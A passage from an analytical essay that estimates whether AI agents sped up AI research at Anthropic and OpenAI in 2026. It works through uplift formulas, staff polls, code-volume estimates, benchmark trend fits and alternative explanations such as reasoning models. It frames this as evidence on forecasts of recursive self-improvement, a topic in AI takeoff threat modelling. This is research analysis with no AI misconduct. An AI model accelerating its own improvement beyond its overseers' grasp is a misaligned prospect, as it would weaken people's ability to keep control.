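| 0.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

A doubling requires a larger increase in labour if labour matters less to AI research. If labour has a weight of 0.3, researchers would need to work up to 39 times as fast, which is hard to believe when they still choose most of the experiments. It is therefore doubtful that AI caused the whole doubling if computing power dominates AI research.

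The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce chips. If researchers ran out of useful things to do while waiting for experiments, no amount of labour would double the pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

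Cotra's last step raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research effort has to grow by 50% a year just to maintain the old pace. After six months at 2.5 times that pace, researchers have used up 15 months' worth of ideas, nine more than at the old pace. Total effort must then be 1.36 times higher to sustain the faster pace, and because labour has half the weight, it must be 1.84 times higher. The starting uplift of 6.25 (2.5 squared) becomes 11.5. This shows how an estimate in the middle of Cotra's range can reach 10 within months.

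### Whether a tenfold uplift is believable

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR had good reason to treat the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents to a survey published in May (METR 2026) reported that AI made them a median of 3 times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same proportions held at Anthropic, working 12 times faster would make the work 6 to 8 times as valuable. That is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, but applying a ratio from a different group of people is a large extrapolation.

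Cotra uses a tenfold uplift to mean that it is as if researchers could do everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking to colleagues, which is a stronger claim than each researcher having ten assistants. The researcher in the invented day would have to finish her eight hours of work in 48 minutes. She could exceed her earlier 2.7-fold limit only if AI also shortened the reading, choosing and discussion, or made her experiments more valuable.

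Kwa (2026) reached a lower figure from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa estimated the labour uplift as the square root of 8, or 2.8, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helped with nothing else. The result hardly changed when he varied how easily code can substitute for other research work. It fell to around 2 if AI's code was nearly twice as long as a person's for the same work. His central estimate was about 2.5.

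Cotra's first two steps convert an uplift of 2.5 into an overall acceleration of only 1.3 to 1.4. Kwa applied a weight of 0.55 on labour directly to the overall pace, and expected that doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. The two estimates are compatible if the uplift grew about fourfold between spring and October. It seems at least as likely that Kwa's figure is somewhat low, because it counts only help with code, and that Cotra's is somewhat high.

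### A jump or a steeper trend

Much of the apparent acceleration could come from a single model. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then went on at its old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

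The difference between a jump and a lasting speedup matters for Dalrymple's forecast. A company can get a jump by training a larger model than usual, whereas a feedback loop should make progress persistently faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, considers whether the model used more computing power than Anthropic's earlier trend would predict, in which case the pace might later fall back. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the benchmarks it uses internally.

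METR's data on unreleased models suggest more than a single jump, since results for the later models kept rising steeply. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

But the data don't rule out a mixture of a jump and a steeper slope. When dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect later research raised this to 1.69. dprkay's best guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. With so few models and such wide error bars, this explanation fits about as well as METR's single change in slope in October 2025.

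### The missing control group

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved in 2026 without AI. METR compared the company with its own past, so anything else that changed in late 2025 could explain the difference.

In a LessWrong comment on METR's findings (in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist proposed an alternative explanation. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement on the ECI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method later.

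Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration appears in three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models seem to explain it. So a change in training can double the pace without much help from agents. OpenAI's faster trend also lasted, so a lasting change at Anthropic is not good evidence of a feedback loop either.

METR partly allows for this, since it gives other factors a large role in late 2025. A late gain from reasoning models could have started Anthropic's acceleration, and AI's own work could have sustained it. The best test would be whether OpenAI, which also relies heavily on agents, sped up a second time in 2026. Epoch AI described Fable 5.2's score as above the trend from before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This may mean that Astra had already broken from that trend, but one or two models are too few to tell. OpenAI said in September that agents were "meaningfully accelerating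 research progress", but expected the overall pace of research to rise less than its counts of code and experiments.

### Progress on work that is hard to test

The AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, and METR says its link to wider ability is uncertain. Benchmark progress could speed up without real research speeding up, particularly if companies train on similar problems.

OpenAI's records of how often agents succeeded at delegated research imply that their 50% time horizon on that work doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tests. There are no comparable figures for 2025, so agents may still have been improving faster than before on real work, though from a lower level and more slowly than on benchmarks.

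Revenue is a poor substitute for tests as a measure of AI progress. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth sped up.

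Gains on well-specified tasks could still speed up AI development, because much of the work of building models is well specified. They would help less with choosing a research direction, where models did worst in METR's November tests. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted would be more informative than revenue or benchmarks, since they should show whether the company was getting better models from the same computing power.

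### Which came first

Dalrymple's forecast, as reported, was that AI would automate a day's research before progress sped up. At Anthropic, at least some of the speedup came first.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–24 | Best model staff probably had | Its 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
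| April–June 2026 | 8 times | Mythos Preview or later | At least 16 hours |

Kwa thinks Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6 internally before the end of 2025, so its staff may have been using a model that met the benchmark reading of the forecast even before Dalrymple's interview. But the steeper AECI trend starts with models that Anthropic had already built by then, including Opus 4.5. The people who developed Opus 4.5 had only weaker models to help them, so day-long automation cannot have caused the start of the acceleration.

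dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months longer to appear in a finished model than improvements in later stages of training. So if researchers started using Opus 4.6 in December, its largest effects might not have shown up until the spring or summer of 2026. This timing fits METR's view that AI became the main cause during the year, and dprkay's guess that the pace rose again recently.

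The data show no sign of a turning point at eight hours. Agents that did two-hour jobs could already save researchers time, and code per person rose steadily as the models improved. In January, Dalrymple wrote that self-improvement was already under way. A gradual feedback loop like this fits that statement better than it fits the newspaper's account, in which automation comes first and acceleration follows.

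On the delegated-work reading, the predicted order has not had a fair test. OpenAI's agents were still failing most day-long assignments in October. If they begin completing more than half of them in early 2027, any resulting speedup will mostly appear in models the company finishes later that year.
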